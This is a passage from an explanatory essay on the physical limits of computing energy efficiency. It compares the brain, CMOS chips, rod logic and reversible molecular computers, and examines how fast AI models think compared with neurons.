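In the debate that followed, one critic asked how the brain could be near a thermodynamic limit when a single signal across a synapse involves about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter (the chemical that carries the signal), plus thousands of ions. Cannell answered that besides passing on one bit, the synapse stores a connection strength, applies it to the signal and adjusts it as the brain learns. But if thinking could be done with simpler operations, the brain would still be using more energy than thinking requires,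 even if its synapses did all this efficiently.

### Getting a bit's energy back

Cannell's figure of 1 eV is based on the assumption that a computer loses all the energy holding a bit in place whenever it erases that bit. DaemonicSigil replies that the computer can recover most of that energy.

The bit is like a ball in one of two dips with a hill between them. The hill has to be high while the bit is stored, or thermal noise will push the ball across. The crude way to erase the bit is to raise one dip until any ball in it rolls into the other. If the ball was in the raised dip, this wastes almost all the energy needed to lift it to the top of the hill.

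The gentler method lowers the hill first, letting noise scramble the old value, which is no longer needed. The machine then slowly nudges the ball to one side and raises the hill again. In a simulation of a similar method, DaemonicSigil got the error rate down to 10^-15 using about 0.8 kT of energy, slightly above the limit of 0.69 kT. The crude method used about 20 kT. The gentler method was slow, taking around 1,200 times as long as a particle typically needs to jump between neighbouring states.

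Cannell disagreed. He compared a computer to dominoes in a windstorm. The dominoes have to be heavy enough not to blow over, so standing a fallen one up again always takes a lot of energy. He argued that whatever moves the hill must also withstand noise, which takes energy too. DaemonicSigil replied that the hill moves in exactly the same way whichever dip the ball is in, so its motion carries no information that anyone would need to erase.

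DaemonicSigil seems to be right about the physics. Mike Frank, a reversible computing researcher whose work both of them had cited, later joined the discussion and confirmed that more complicated ways of erasing can, in theory, get closer to kT ln 2. He added that they generally take longer, and that most analyses ignore the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial.

A recent experiment shows that the heat a switch gives off depends on how one drives it. SLAC (2026), a US national laboratory, describes work on liquid crystals, whose molecules rotate when researchers apply a voltage. The team cut the waste heat by more than 60% by changing the shape of the voltage pattern. This is a modest saving, a factor of about 2.5, and the team tested a model system rather than a working computer.

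### What a wire has to cost

Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving one. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023) points out that all the digital information on Earth travels around the sun every year using almost no energy.

The commenter spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, checked Cannell's figure against a real coaxial cable, the kind with a central conductor inside a metal sleeve. If someone feeds 1 watt at 5 gigahertz into 100 metres of it, more than nine-tenths of the power turns into heat on the way. What reaches the far end is still billions of times stronger than the thermal noise. A standard formula gives the most information that a noisy channel can carry:

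capacity = bandwidth × log2(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

This cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second. Dividing the heat by the bits carried and the cable's length gives 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is 1/200 of the low end of Cannell's range. Ege Erdil, who had suggested testing the claim on a cable, showed that the energy needed per bit keeps falling as the signal weakens, although the cable then carries information more slowly.

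Cannell replied that real coaxial links use 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and that he had been writing about the fine, dense wiring inside chips and brains. He regretted calling his figure fundamental. Even his numbers for real links are below 10 femtojoules, so the cable does break the bound as he first stated it. But coaxial cable is far too thick to fit on a chip, so it doesn't solve the problem for chip designers.

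Byrnes offers a different explanation of why chip wires cost as much as they do. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, because the voltage has to block electrons that heat is jostling one at a time. A wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a readable signal. Engineers use the transistor's voltage for both, since that is much simpler. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage:

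(500 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 500,000

Chips use roughly half a million times more energy in their wires than the signals require. Byrnes describes several possible remedies, including a tiny mechanical switch that a much lower voltage could move because it carries the charge of many electrons, and a miniature converter that steps up the voltage just before each transistor. He believes the physics of at least some of these ideas is sound but doesn't expect to see them in commercial chips soon.

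Cannell's best remaining argument is that evolution and engineers arrived at wiring with similar energy use. He estimates that the thinnest nerve fibres use about 1 eV per bit per nanometre, and that fibres with an insulating sheath use perhaps a twentieth of that, which is similar to copper wires on chips. Because the materials are completely different, he takes the similarity as evidence of a hard trade-off between a wire's size and its energy use. He may well be right, but such a trade-off would still allow something bigger, slower or colder to use less energy, which a thermodynamic limit would rule out.

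### Cooling a smaller brain

Cannell also argues that the brain couldn't be much smaller without overheating. He uses a formula for objects that lose heat only by radiating it, as a planet does in space. For a surface of 0.01 square metres giving off 10 watts, the formula gives a temperature high enough to boil blood. A brain a tenth as wide using the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin, or 900°C.

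But blood cools the brain, and chips have fans or liquid cooling, so one critic called the radiation formula basically irrelevant. If every dimension were halved, the critic argued, the wires would be half as long and use half the power. The surface would shrink to a quarter, so each square millimetre would have to shed twice as much heat. But the heat would also have only half as far to travel, which would double the rate at which a given temperature difference drives it out. The temperature might therefore not rise, though the critic wasn't confident that real devices would behave like this.

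Cannell said he had used the formula only to show how hot a computer would get without active cooling. He also pointed out that shortening the wires doesn't reduce the energy used at the synapses, so a smaller brain would still produce more heat per unit of surface. That seems a reasonable explanation of why animals don't have smaller brains. But it has little relevance to a computer cooled with liquid nitrogen, which the critic also mentioned, and none to how much energy each operation needs.

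### The prize and the narrower claim

A small prize prompted much of this argument. In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, invited people to check Cannell's technical claims. He promised to reward entries that moved the debate forward, and said he would not rule on who was right. More than a hundred comments followed. In July he gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Erdil, and Cannell paid part of the prize money.

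Gietelink Oldenziel was at first very sympathetic to Cannell's view and had given a talk on it, but he became much more sceptical. He thought the model of a wire as a row of tiles was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible and important. He described his assessment as a layman's, so his change of mind is weak evidence about the physics. The cable calculation is better evidence because anyone can check it.

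Cannell had meanwhile narrowed his claim in the comments on DaemonicSigil's essay. He wrote that he had only ever meant conventional, irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He accepted that reversible computers could eventually be more efficient, but noted that very few people were working on them.

His critics thought this conceded the important part, because a superhuman AI system that could invent new hardware wouldn't be held back for long by a limit on today's kind. Cannell replied that he was arguing against a particular scenario, in which an AI system running on ordinary chips rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more efficient within days. He also argued that Yudkowsky must have had conventional computers in mind, since the energy used to pump ions would be irrelevant to a comparison with an exotic computer.

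The limits of conventional hardware matter for that scenario because a program can't change the physics of the chip it runs on. They matter less for the question of what anyone could ever build.

### The limits of ordinary chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional chips could become. CMOS is the transistor technology that nearly all processors use. Erdil is the same person who suggested the cable test. The team added up two costs for each operation:

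energy = (heat per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire takes up at a given voltage. The team also considered the current that leaks through idle transistors but found that it would hardly matter. For each remaining quantity they chose a range, from very optimistic to fairly cautious:

| Quantity | Range |
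|---|---|
| Heat per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Transistors switched (and wires charged) per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

They then drew random values from these ranges many times to get a spread of estimates. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a typical uncertainty of a factor of five either way. That would be about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. Efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

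Even this ideal chip would use about 70,000 times the Landauer limit for each 4-bit operation. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy needed rises with the square of the precision, so an 8-bit operation would take four times as much, or about 5,300 eV, which is close to the 6,000 eV for Cannell's analogue multiplication. The agreement is partly luck, given the wide ranges, but it suggests that he was about right on the energy needed for an 8-bit multiplication in conventional hardware.

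The same figures give a comparison with the brain, at 20 watts:

| Estimate of the brain's computing | Brain's operations per joule | Chip limit ÷ brain, at 8 bits | Chip limit ÷ brain, at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10^13 FLOP/s) | 5 × 10^11 | 2,400 | 9,400 |
| Central (10^15) | 5 × 10^13 | 24 | 94 |
| High (10^17) | 5 × 10^15 | 0.24 | 0.94 |

On the central estimate, the best possible ordinary chip would be 24 to 94 times more efficient than the brain. That would make Cannell's narrower claim roughly right, although it somewhat overrates the brain's efficiency. On the high estimate, ordinary chips might never catch up with the brain. NVIDIA's Rubin does about 7 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule, including the energy used by its share of the site's other equipment. That is already 14 times the low estimate for the brain, but only a seventh of the central one.

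This comparison favours chips in one important way. Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, while the brain's 20 watts power everything, including memory and keeping its cells alive. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* describes a digital chip in which adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules and fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much. A chip that fetched a connection strength from memory for every operation would fall far short of the limit in the table.

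Better software could shift the comparison the other way, because the table gives the energy per operation and a better program would need fewer operations.

Yudkowsky's factor of half a million is still a fair rough estimate of how far the brain is from the Landauer limit, if each of 10^15 operations erases about 16 bits. Ordinary engineering may not be able to close that gap. Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves room for only a 24-fold improvement at the same precision. Most of the rest would have to come from machines that recover their signal energy. The team left these out because they would require a substantially different kind of chip.

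## Rod logic and other molecular computers

A computer can be mechanical instead of electronic. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, describes a calculating machine that Thomas Fowler built from sliding wooden rods in the 1840s. Drexler's rod logic, which he worked out in his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, applies the same idea to rods about a nanometre wide. Nobody has built such a computer, but on the published figures, one the size of a grain of sand could match the brain in both operations per second and memory. Designs of this kind can also recover much of their signal energy.

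### Locks, gates and registers

The machine is a solid block with a rod in each of its channels. Each rod can slide between two positions, which stand for 0 and 1. One set of rods crosses another at right angles, and each rod has knobs at chosen points along its length. Two crossing rods form a lock when a knob on the first can sit in the path of a knob on the second. The second rod can't move while the first rod's knob is in the way, but it can once the first rod has slid that knob clear.

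A clock, which here is a part that moves back and forth at a steady rate, drives the rods through springs. One cycle goes roughly like this:

1. All the rods start at rest.
2. The clock moves the input rods into place, each at 0 or 1.
3. The clock pulls on the output rod. If nothing blocks the rod, it slides. If a knob blocks it, it stays put and its spring stretches.
4. The output rod holds its position while it acts as an input to the next row of locks.
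5. The clock lets go in reverse order, outputs first and inputs last. The rods return to rest, and the stretched springs give back most of their energy.

Two locks can make a logic gate. Suppose an output rod crosses two input rods, and each input rod blocks it unless that input is 1. The output rod then slides only when both inputs are 1. If sliding counts as 0 and staying put counts as 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. This is a NAND gate, and NAND gates alone are enough to build any logical function.

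A light push can move an unblocked input rod, and the rod's knob can then stop an output rod that the clock is pulling much harder. This keeps signals from fading as they pass through many rows of locks.

The gates lose their results at every reset, so the machine also needs registers to carry bits from one cycle to the next. In Freitas's simplified version, a register is a channel with a small ball in it and a movable barrier in the middle. The ball is on one side for 0 and on the other for 1. Writing a new bit takes four steps:

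1. The barrier drops, and heat knocks the ball about until it could be on either side.
2. A rod with a spring pushes the ball to the 0 side. This erases the old bit and releases about the Landauer limit in heat.
3. To store a 0, the barrier rises again. To store a 1, an input rod first pushes the ball across against the spring, and then the barrier rises.
4. The spring rod withdraws. If the bit is a 1, this returns the energy that went into squeezing the spring.

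### The published figures

The figures come from calculations, not from measurements:

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Volume of a gate | 16 cubic nanometres |
| Volume of a one-bit register | 40 cubic nanometres |
| Time for a rod to switch | 0.05 to 0.1 nanoseconds |
| Energy per lock operation | 10^-21 joules |
| Instructions per joule | 10^16 |
| Instructions per second per cubic metre | 10^28 |
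| Heat per cubic metre | 10^12 watts |

The efficiency and density figures are for a sample computer that Drexler designed, with a million gates, 100,000 rods and 10,000 registers. It would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide, smaller than most bacteria, and carry out about a billion instructions per second on 60 nanowatts.

That works out at 6 × 10^-17 joules per instruction, about 20,000 times the Landauer limit. The ratio is high because each instruction uses many parts. Freitas puts the loss at 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per gate per cycle, or 1.3 × 10^-17 joules for a million gates. If the computer also resets all 10,000 registers in every cycle, erasing their bits must release at least 3 × 10^-17 joules, about half the total.

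The energy per lock is less certain than it appears in the table. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989) gave the figure of 10^-21 joules in a newsgroup post, *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules*, for locks that switch in 50 picoseconds. This is nearly 80 times Freitas's figure. Speed may explain part of the difference, since Freitas describes a later and slower version of the design. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, lists the book's own claim as less than 10^-21 joules, which is consistent with both figures. If each of a million gates used 10^-21 joules per instruction, the computer would execute only 10^15 instructions per joule.

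An efficiency of 10^16 instructions per joule is about 1,400 times what NVIDIA's Rubin chip achieves for 8-bit operations, but only about eight times the limit Ho and colleagues estimated for ordinary chips at that precision. The comparison is rough, because an instruction may do more than one 8-bit operation and their limit leaves out memory. Still, rod logic's main advantage over the best possible silicon seems to be its small size.

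A rod logic computer would probably be slower than electronics of the same size. Rods are made of atoms, which are thousands of times heavier than electrons, and a push travels along a diamond rod at the speed of sound in diamond. Freitas thinks electronic devices on this scale could switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

### A brain in a grain of sand

Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. If one instruction does the work of one FLOP, a rod-logic machine that matches it needs:

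10^15 instructions per second ÷ 10^28 per cubic metre = 10^-13 cubic metres

10^15 instructions per second ÷ 10^16 per joule = 0.1 watts

The volume is a cube about 46 micrometres wide, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper. It would hold a million of Drexler's sample computers.

Cooling would make the cube somewhat larger. Drexler's proposed system, which pumps a refrigerant through branching channels, could remove 100,000 watts of heat per cubic centimetre, but a solid block of his computers would produce ten times as much. If the computers fill only a tenth of the space, the cube grows to 0.1 millimetres on a side.

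Memory takes up far more room. The million computers have 10^10 registers between them, which hold a little over a gigabyte. A byte for each of 10^14 synapses comes to nearly 10^15 bits, and storing those in registers takes:

10^15 × 40 cubic nanometres = 4 × 10^-11 cubic metres

This is a cube 0.34 millimetres wide, with 400 times the volume of the processors. Rod logic therefore has the same imbalance between arithmetic and memory as present chips. Freitas also describes a molecular tape that would hold 1,000 times as many bits in the same volume. But a machine would have to wind through the tape to find anything, and a brain needs to access its synapses in no fixed order.

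A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres, so even with registers the machine would be about 30 million times smaller. The brain uses 20 watts and the machine would use 0.1, so the energy saving would be only 200-fold.

Even that number depends on what an instruction can do. The brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations per second on the middle estimate, so the calculation allows ten instructions for each operation. A simple processor might need more, because it has to fetch the synapse's strength, apply it to the right neuron and work out how the effect fades, and each step may take several instructions.

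| Instructions per synaptic operation | Instructions per second | Power | Width of the processor cube | Energy saving over the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^14 | 0.01 watts | 0.02 mm | 2,000-fold |
| 10 | 10^15 | 0.1 watts | 0.05 mm | 200-fold |
| 100 | 10^16 | 1 watt | 0.1 mm | 20-fold |
| 1,000 | 10^17 | 10 watts | 0.2 mm | 2-fold |

The machine is tiny in every row, but at 1,000 instructions per synaptic operation (the bottom row) it still uses half as much energy as a brain. The table also leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from memory. With Merkle's higher figure for each lock, the machine would use ten times as much energy in every row, and in the bottom row it would use five times as much as a brain.

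### Computing without erasing

Energy use could fall much further if the machine stopped erasing bits. In a reversible computer, every step preserves enough information to undo it. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) defines an operation as reversible if no final state can come from two different starting states.

A NAND gate that discards its inputs fails this test because an output of 1 could have come from any of three of the four possible input pairs. A Fredkin gate takes in three bits, and the first determines whether the other two swap places. It passes the test because each of the eight possible inputs gives a different output. Running that output through the gate again restores the original input.

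Fredkin gates can do ordinary logic too. If the third input is always 0, one of the outputs is 1 only when the first two inputs are both 1. But the other outputs are left over, and a long program would soon fill its memory with them. Erasing them would release heat.

Charles Bennett found a way round this. The machine runs the program forwards, copies the answer to a separate part of memory and then runs the program backwards, which returns every leftover to its starting value. This takes about twice as many steps and needs extra memory to hold the leftovers until they are cleared.

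A machine need not release heat when it resets a bit if it still holds the information that produced the bit. According to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, the minimum heat is zero if the reset procedure is matched to the bit's value. If the machine uses the same procedure whatever the value, the minimum for a random bit is the Landauer limit.

The machine must also move slowly, because the relevant friction rises with speed. A part that takes twice as long over the same movement loses half as much energy. A reversible machine has no fixed minimum energy per operation, but it must run more slowly to use less energy. Freitas reports Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible operation could cut rod logic's energy per instruction at least 100-fold at a slower clock speed. The machine that matches the brain would then use about a milliwatt. It would need more processors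 to make up for the slower clock, but they would take up little space, since a million of them fit into a speck.

Other molecular computers could use the same method. Lent, Liu and Lu (2006), in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata and the limits to binary logic*, studied a design in which each molecule stores a bit in the arrangement of its charge and influences its neighbours without current flowing between them. They calculated how much heat it would give off under two ways of timing the clock. In one, called Bennett clocking, the clock holds every intermediate bit in place until a block of work is finished, then releases the bits in reverse order.

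### Links and hinges

Sliding rods rub against their channels. Merkle later helped design a mechanical computer with no sliding parts. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2019) describes this design, in which all the logic consists of stiff bars and the hinges that connect them.

The basic part is a parallelogram of bars, hinged at the corners and fixed at the bottom. It can stand upright for 0 or lean to the right for 1. It can still move with a third side bar added, as long as that bar is parallel to the other two and the same length. If the third bar is at a different angle, the parallelogram jams.

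A lock consists of two parallelograms with one connecting bar between them. When both are upright, either can lean. If one leans, the connecting bar tilts with it. The bar is then no longer parallel to the other parallelogram's uprights, so the other can't move. If 0 means upright and 1 means leaning, the lock can be at (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1), but not at (1,1).

The other main part is the balance, a bar that the clock pushes at its centre. Each end connects to a lock. If one lock has jammed its end, the push moves the other end, so the locks determine which path the clock's movement takes. The design represents each bit with two bars, one that moves for a 0 and one that moves for a 1. Merkle and colleagues show how to combine locks and balances into a NAND gate, an adder and a Fredkin gate.

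Memory is harder, because a register's inputs must not affect it while it holds a bit, and the parts of this machine never disconnect. A chain of cells driven by a four-phase clock solves this problem. Each cell copies its bit to the next cell before resetting, so at least one cell always holds the bit. Four cells in a row can store one bit, and running the clock backwards moves the bit back along the chain.

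Merkle and colleagues use earlier calculations of friction in molecular hinges to estimate that each hinge would lose 2.4 × 10^-27 joules at 100 million cycles per second. A whole lock would lose about ten times as much, which is less than 1/100,000 of the Landauer limit. To benefit from this, the machine would have to use reversible logic.

The drawback is size, since the molecular model of a lock has 120,695 atoms and measures 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, nearly 400 times the volume of a rod-logic gate. If one such lock could replace each gate in Drexler's sample computer, ten million of these computers, each running 100 million instructions per second, would provide 10^15 instructions per second from a cube 0.4 millimetres wide. Friction in the hinges would use only 24 microwatts. But a real gate needs several locks, and energy would also be lost outside the hinges.

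Mechanical computers can also lose the energy of their moving parts. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, object that in earlier designs the parts must start and stop in every cycle. The moving parts carry far more energy than heat alone would give them, and any that the machine doesn't recover is wasted. Springs can recover some of it. In a very good vacuum, the vibrating arm of an atomic force microscope loses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its energy for each radian of its swing (about a sixth of a full cycle). Seet and colleagues expect logic gates to lose a larger share.

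Merkle and colleagues assume that half the lock's mass moves back and forth at up to 6.28 metres per second, which gives it a kinetic energy of about 1.8 × 10^-20 joules. If it recovered energy as well as the worse of those microscope arms, it would lose about 0.6% per cycle, or 10^-22 joules. That is over 4,000 times the energy lost to friction in the hinges, but still less than a twentieth of the Landauer limit. At a billion cycles per second, the parts would move ten times as fast and lose 100 times as much energy per cycle, which would exceed the limit. So the design could probably beat the Landauer limit, but only at modest speeds.

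### Simulated molecular gates

Seet and colleagues designed smaller gates whose parts move with little energy beyond what heat gives them. Chemists can't make such gates yet, so the team tested them in a computer simulation. Each part was a rigid group of beads, and each bead represented a cluster of atoms with up to 120 times the mass of a hydrogen atom. The beads repelled one another at close range, springs held the parts together, and the program added random kicks and drag to simulate air at room temperature.

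A rotating field drove every gate in the same way, whatever data the gate held. When the field turned, an arm pushed a clutch into place, connecting an input to the gate. The NAND gate had a pair of freely turning wings that could follow a 0 on either input, so the output became 0 only when both inputs were 1. A wedge then strengthened the signal by pushing the output further in the direction it had already moved.

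The team first checked the simulation against theory by overwriting a single bit. As they slowed the clock, the work needed fell towards the Landauer limit. Running the process backwards recovered nearly the same amount of work.

In 120,000 runs at 1.44 billion cycles per second, the NAND gate made no errors at room temperature or at four times that absolute temperature (1,192 kelvin). It wasted less energy at slower clock speeds, as expected of a reversible gate.

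Connecting gates was harder. When the team fed the output of one gate straight into another, the last gate was wrong 4.6% of the time in a chain of two and 12.9% in a chain of three. A long chain is springier than a single gate, and the wedges pushed before the signal had arrived. The team fixed this by staggering the clock so that each gate strengthened its output before the next gate connected to it, and no gate let go until every later one had. A chain of four gates then made no errors in 60,000 runs at up to three times room temperature.

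Finally, they built a half-adder, a circuit of three NAND gates that adds two bits. With extra wedges, it made no errors in 4,800 runs of each input change at twice room temperature, though the wedges made it slower.

A computer with a million gates and a billion cycles per second performs 10^15 gate operations per second, so its gates would need to fail far less often than once in 4,800 runs. The room-temperature error rate can be estimated from the hotter simulations with the formula e^(−E/kT) from the discussion of reliable bits. At three times room temperature, the improved half-adder's worst error rate was about 2 in 1,000. Cutting the temperature to a third cubes that rate, giving about 10^-8, or more than 20 errors per second in a single half-adder at the simulated speed of 2.87 billion cycles per second. The extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that the circuit would need stronger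 parts or error correction before anyone could build a processor from it.

The simulation also leaves out some difficulties. The circuits have no memory, the beads don't correspond to any particular molecule, and the team assumed that the energy needed to turn the driving field would be negligible when shared among many gates.

### Would heat shake the rods out of place?

At this scale, heat moves every part of a rod logic computer, so a rod might shift from 0 to 1 by itself or slip past a knob that should stop it.

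One critic bases this objection on a general rule of physics that the friction on a part determines the strength of the random thermal kicks it receives, because both come from contact with jostling atoms. From Drexler's figure for the energy lost by a moving rod, the critic calculated that the kicks would typically shift the rod by about 0.7 nanometres in a cycle, which is about as far as it can stray before the machine misreads it.

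A defender of the design replied that the rods can't move that far. Knobs press against stops at each end of a rod's travel, and their atoms repel one another about as stiffly as a chemical bond. A bond between two carbon atoms would break long before it stretched by 0.7 nanometres, and heat rarely breaks such bonds at room temperature. The critic accepted that the stops would hold a rod if they worked as described.

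The critic's other argument is harder to answer. Drexler's figures for friction and noise are nearly as low as quantum mechanics allows, a level that even a flawless block of diamond could barely reach. Loose rods that slide and knock against one another should do much worse, so the critic thinks the real losses would be at least 100 to 1,000 times higher. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* also identifies friction between the rods and their sleeves as the main loss in Drexler's analysis.

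If the energy loss in each gate were 100 times Freitas's figure, a machine that matched the brain would use about 1.3 watts. At 1,000 times, it would use 13 watts, not much less than the brain. If the objection is right, rod logic could lose nearly all of its energy advantage, though the machine would still be very small.

Both sides agreed that larger and slower rods would reduce the problem. Making the design ten times wider in every direction would multiply its volume by 1,000, so the machine in the earlier calculation, including its memory, would be a cube 3.4 millimetres wide. The critic expects that such a machine could work but doubts it would compete with transistors. That seems the most likely outcome if the friction estimates are wrong, because much of the case for rods over transistors depends on low losses.

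### Building it atom by atom

Even a perfect design needs a factory that can put atoms in the right places. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that no such factory could work. As Rintamaki recounts, Smalley argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat, because controlling a reaction takes tools for about ten atoms and there isn't room for them all. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom would bond to the tool and not come off.

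Drexler replied that around three atoms could be enough at the point of contact, and that researchers had already picked atoms up and put them down. In 1990 a team at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name on a very cold nickel surface. In 2003 a Japanese team used a microscope tip to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and replace them, using only mechanical force.

These experiments contradict Smalley's claim that it can't happen at all, but moving atoms on a surface is far from building a solid machine. According to calculations in a 2008 study, about nine molecular tools should be enough to build diamond structures, but Rintamaki found no published experiments that directly followed up on the study. He thinks Drexler won the argument with Smalley, but counts only a handful of relevant experiments in three decades. He says nobody has used the method to build a motor,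 let alone a machine that assembles other machines.

Assembly speed is another obstacle. Drexler's sample computer has a mass of about 10^-16 kilograms, or five billion atoms if they are mostly carbon. A microscope that placed one atom per second would need about 160 years to build it. A hundred such microscopes would need about a billion years to build the registers for a whole brain.

Freitas concludes from this bottleneck that the builders would have to be molecular too. An arm a million times smaller than a microscope could place perhaps a million atoms per second, but making enough arms would take too long unless huge numbers of them worked at once, most usefully by copying themselves. So a rod-logic computer of useful size depends on self-replicating machines or a factory of comparable ability, and nobody has built either.

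### What people have built

Mechanical logic exists at larger sizes. In 1990 engineers at the University of Minnesota made sliding logic gates about 30 micrometres long. In 1996 researchers made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres wide and moved it back and forth with a microscope tip. They noted that it resembled one of Drexler's gates. Neither device was a computer. Merkle and colleagues calculate that existing micromachining could fit the mechanical equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971, on a silicon square 2.8 centimetres wide.

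Physicists have also tried to measure how little energy a mechanical gate can use. *Sub kBT micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate* (2015) describes an OR gate made from a tiny flexible beam that bends when a voltage on either of two inputs attracts it. The team reported that the gate used less than kT per operation at room temperature when run slowly. Kish (2016) replied that they had left out the largest use of energy, charging the input electrode, and that all of this energy turns into heat by the end of a cycle. He put the true minimum at 70 to 100 kT, the same as for ordinary chips. His objection concerns how the voltage is supplied, and a circuit that recovered the charge could avoid part of this loss, but it does show that efficient moving parts alone don't make a computer efficient.

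DNA computers are molecular computers that people have actually built. Their signals are strands of DNA that drift through water until they meet matching strands. Huge numbers of strands can react at once, and DNA stores information about 100 times more densely than rod-logic registers would. But Seet and colleagues describe DNA gates as very slow, because molecules have to drift together and bonds have to break.

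According to Freitas, a particle 2 nanometres wide drifts about 26 nanometres through water in a microsecond. Drifting twice as far takes four times as long, so covering a micrometre takes about 1.5 milliseconds. If a rod could be built, it could switch about 15 million times in that period.

Reversible computing has advanced furthest in ordinary silicon. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported tests of a chip that reuses some of the energy from each switching operation by passing electric charge back and forth between its circuits and a resonator, an electrical version of a pendulum. By the company's own measurements, this cut energy use by less than half.

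## Speed, copies and cost

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second. A chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second, and signals cross its wires at roughly half the speed of light. As Cannell notes in *Brain Efficiency*, the brain is about a million times slower in both respects. If a machine could turn all of that speed advantage into faster thinking, it could do a thousand years of human thought in about nine hours.

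### The argument from clock speed

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares claim a smaller gap in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain their figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website. They assume that a fast neuron fires 100 times per second and that imitating one impulse takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another. For a transistor that switches a billion times per second, this gives:

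10^9 switches per second ÷ 1,000 = 10^6 impulses per second

10^6 ÷ 100 = 10,000 times faster than a neuron

The 1,000 is the number of steps in sequence, not the total number of transistors. Imitating a neuron with thousands of synapses might take an enormous number of transistors, but transistors that work in parallel add no delay. So a critic who objects that a neuron does far more than 1,000 operations would also have to show that those operations can't run in parallel.

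Yudkowsky and Soares use the figure to illustrate what physics allows, not to describe a machine. It seems reasonable for a machine with a separate circuit for every neuron. Current AI chips instead use the same circuits to process one part of a network after another, and have to fetch each part from memory.

Cannell replies that running faster takes more energy. He estimates that an artificial brain as efficient as ours would use 10 watts at the brain's own speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. A brain-sized object giving off 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the sun. A large network also needs an enormous memory, which is slow on a fixed energy budget, so moving data uses up the machine's potential speed.

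But the energy per thought stays the same in this calculation. Ten watts for a second and 10 megawatts for a microsecond both come to 10 joules, so the difficulty is getting rid of the heat. Cannell says a brain-sized machine using 10 kilowatts would give off about as much heat per unit of surface area as a graphics processor, which people already know how to cool. His figures therefore allow for a brain-like machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, if anyone could build one that stores its connection strengths where it uses them.

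### Where the clock ticks go

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil explains why AI models run slower than their chips' clock speeds suggest. On NVIDIA's A100, a graphics processor from 2020, reading the nearest memory takes about 30 clock cycles, and reading the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Multiplying two tables of numbers, the basic operation in a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and a multiplication large enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100.

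A typical large model has around 100 layers, and each needs at least two multiplications in sequence. The model can't start on the next token until it has finished the last one, so:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

At 20 milliseconds per token, a user receives 50 tokens per second, and the chip's clock ticks about 28 million times for each token. The chip can work on many users' requests during those 20 milliseconds, which raises its throughput but doesn't give any one user a faster answer.

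Erdil concluded that AI models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He pointed out that a brain's 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to run the models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. But people can't use their brains that way, so this capacity doesn't shorten the time they take to reply, which is what matters to someone waiting for an answer.

A commenter who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in the network its own multiplying circuit, so that nothing would have to be fetched from memory. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as many of these circuits as NVIDIA's H100 has. The commenter thought such a machine could run about a million times faster than the brain.

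Erdil replied that the circuits for a network with 10^15 connections would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes more than 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, which would limit steps that involve the whole machine to about 300,000 per second. This limit rules out a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, but still allows 300 times the brain's fastest rate. The machine's cost is a better objection. The commenter expected nobody to build one soon, because chips that many users share earn more money.

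### How fast models actually write

How fast models produce text is easier to measure. People speak at about 150 words per minute and read silently at about 240, and a token is about three-quarters of a word. Cannell's figure of 10 tokens per second for thought is a rough estimate, based on the brain taking about 100 steps per second.

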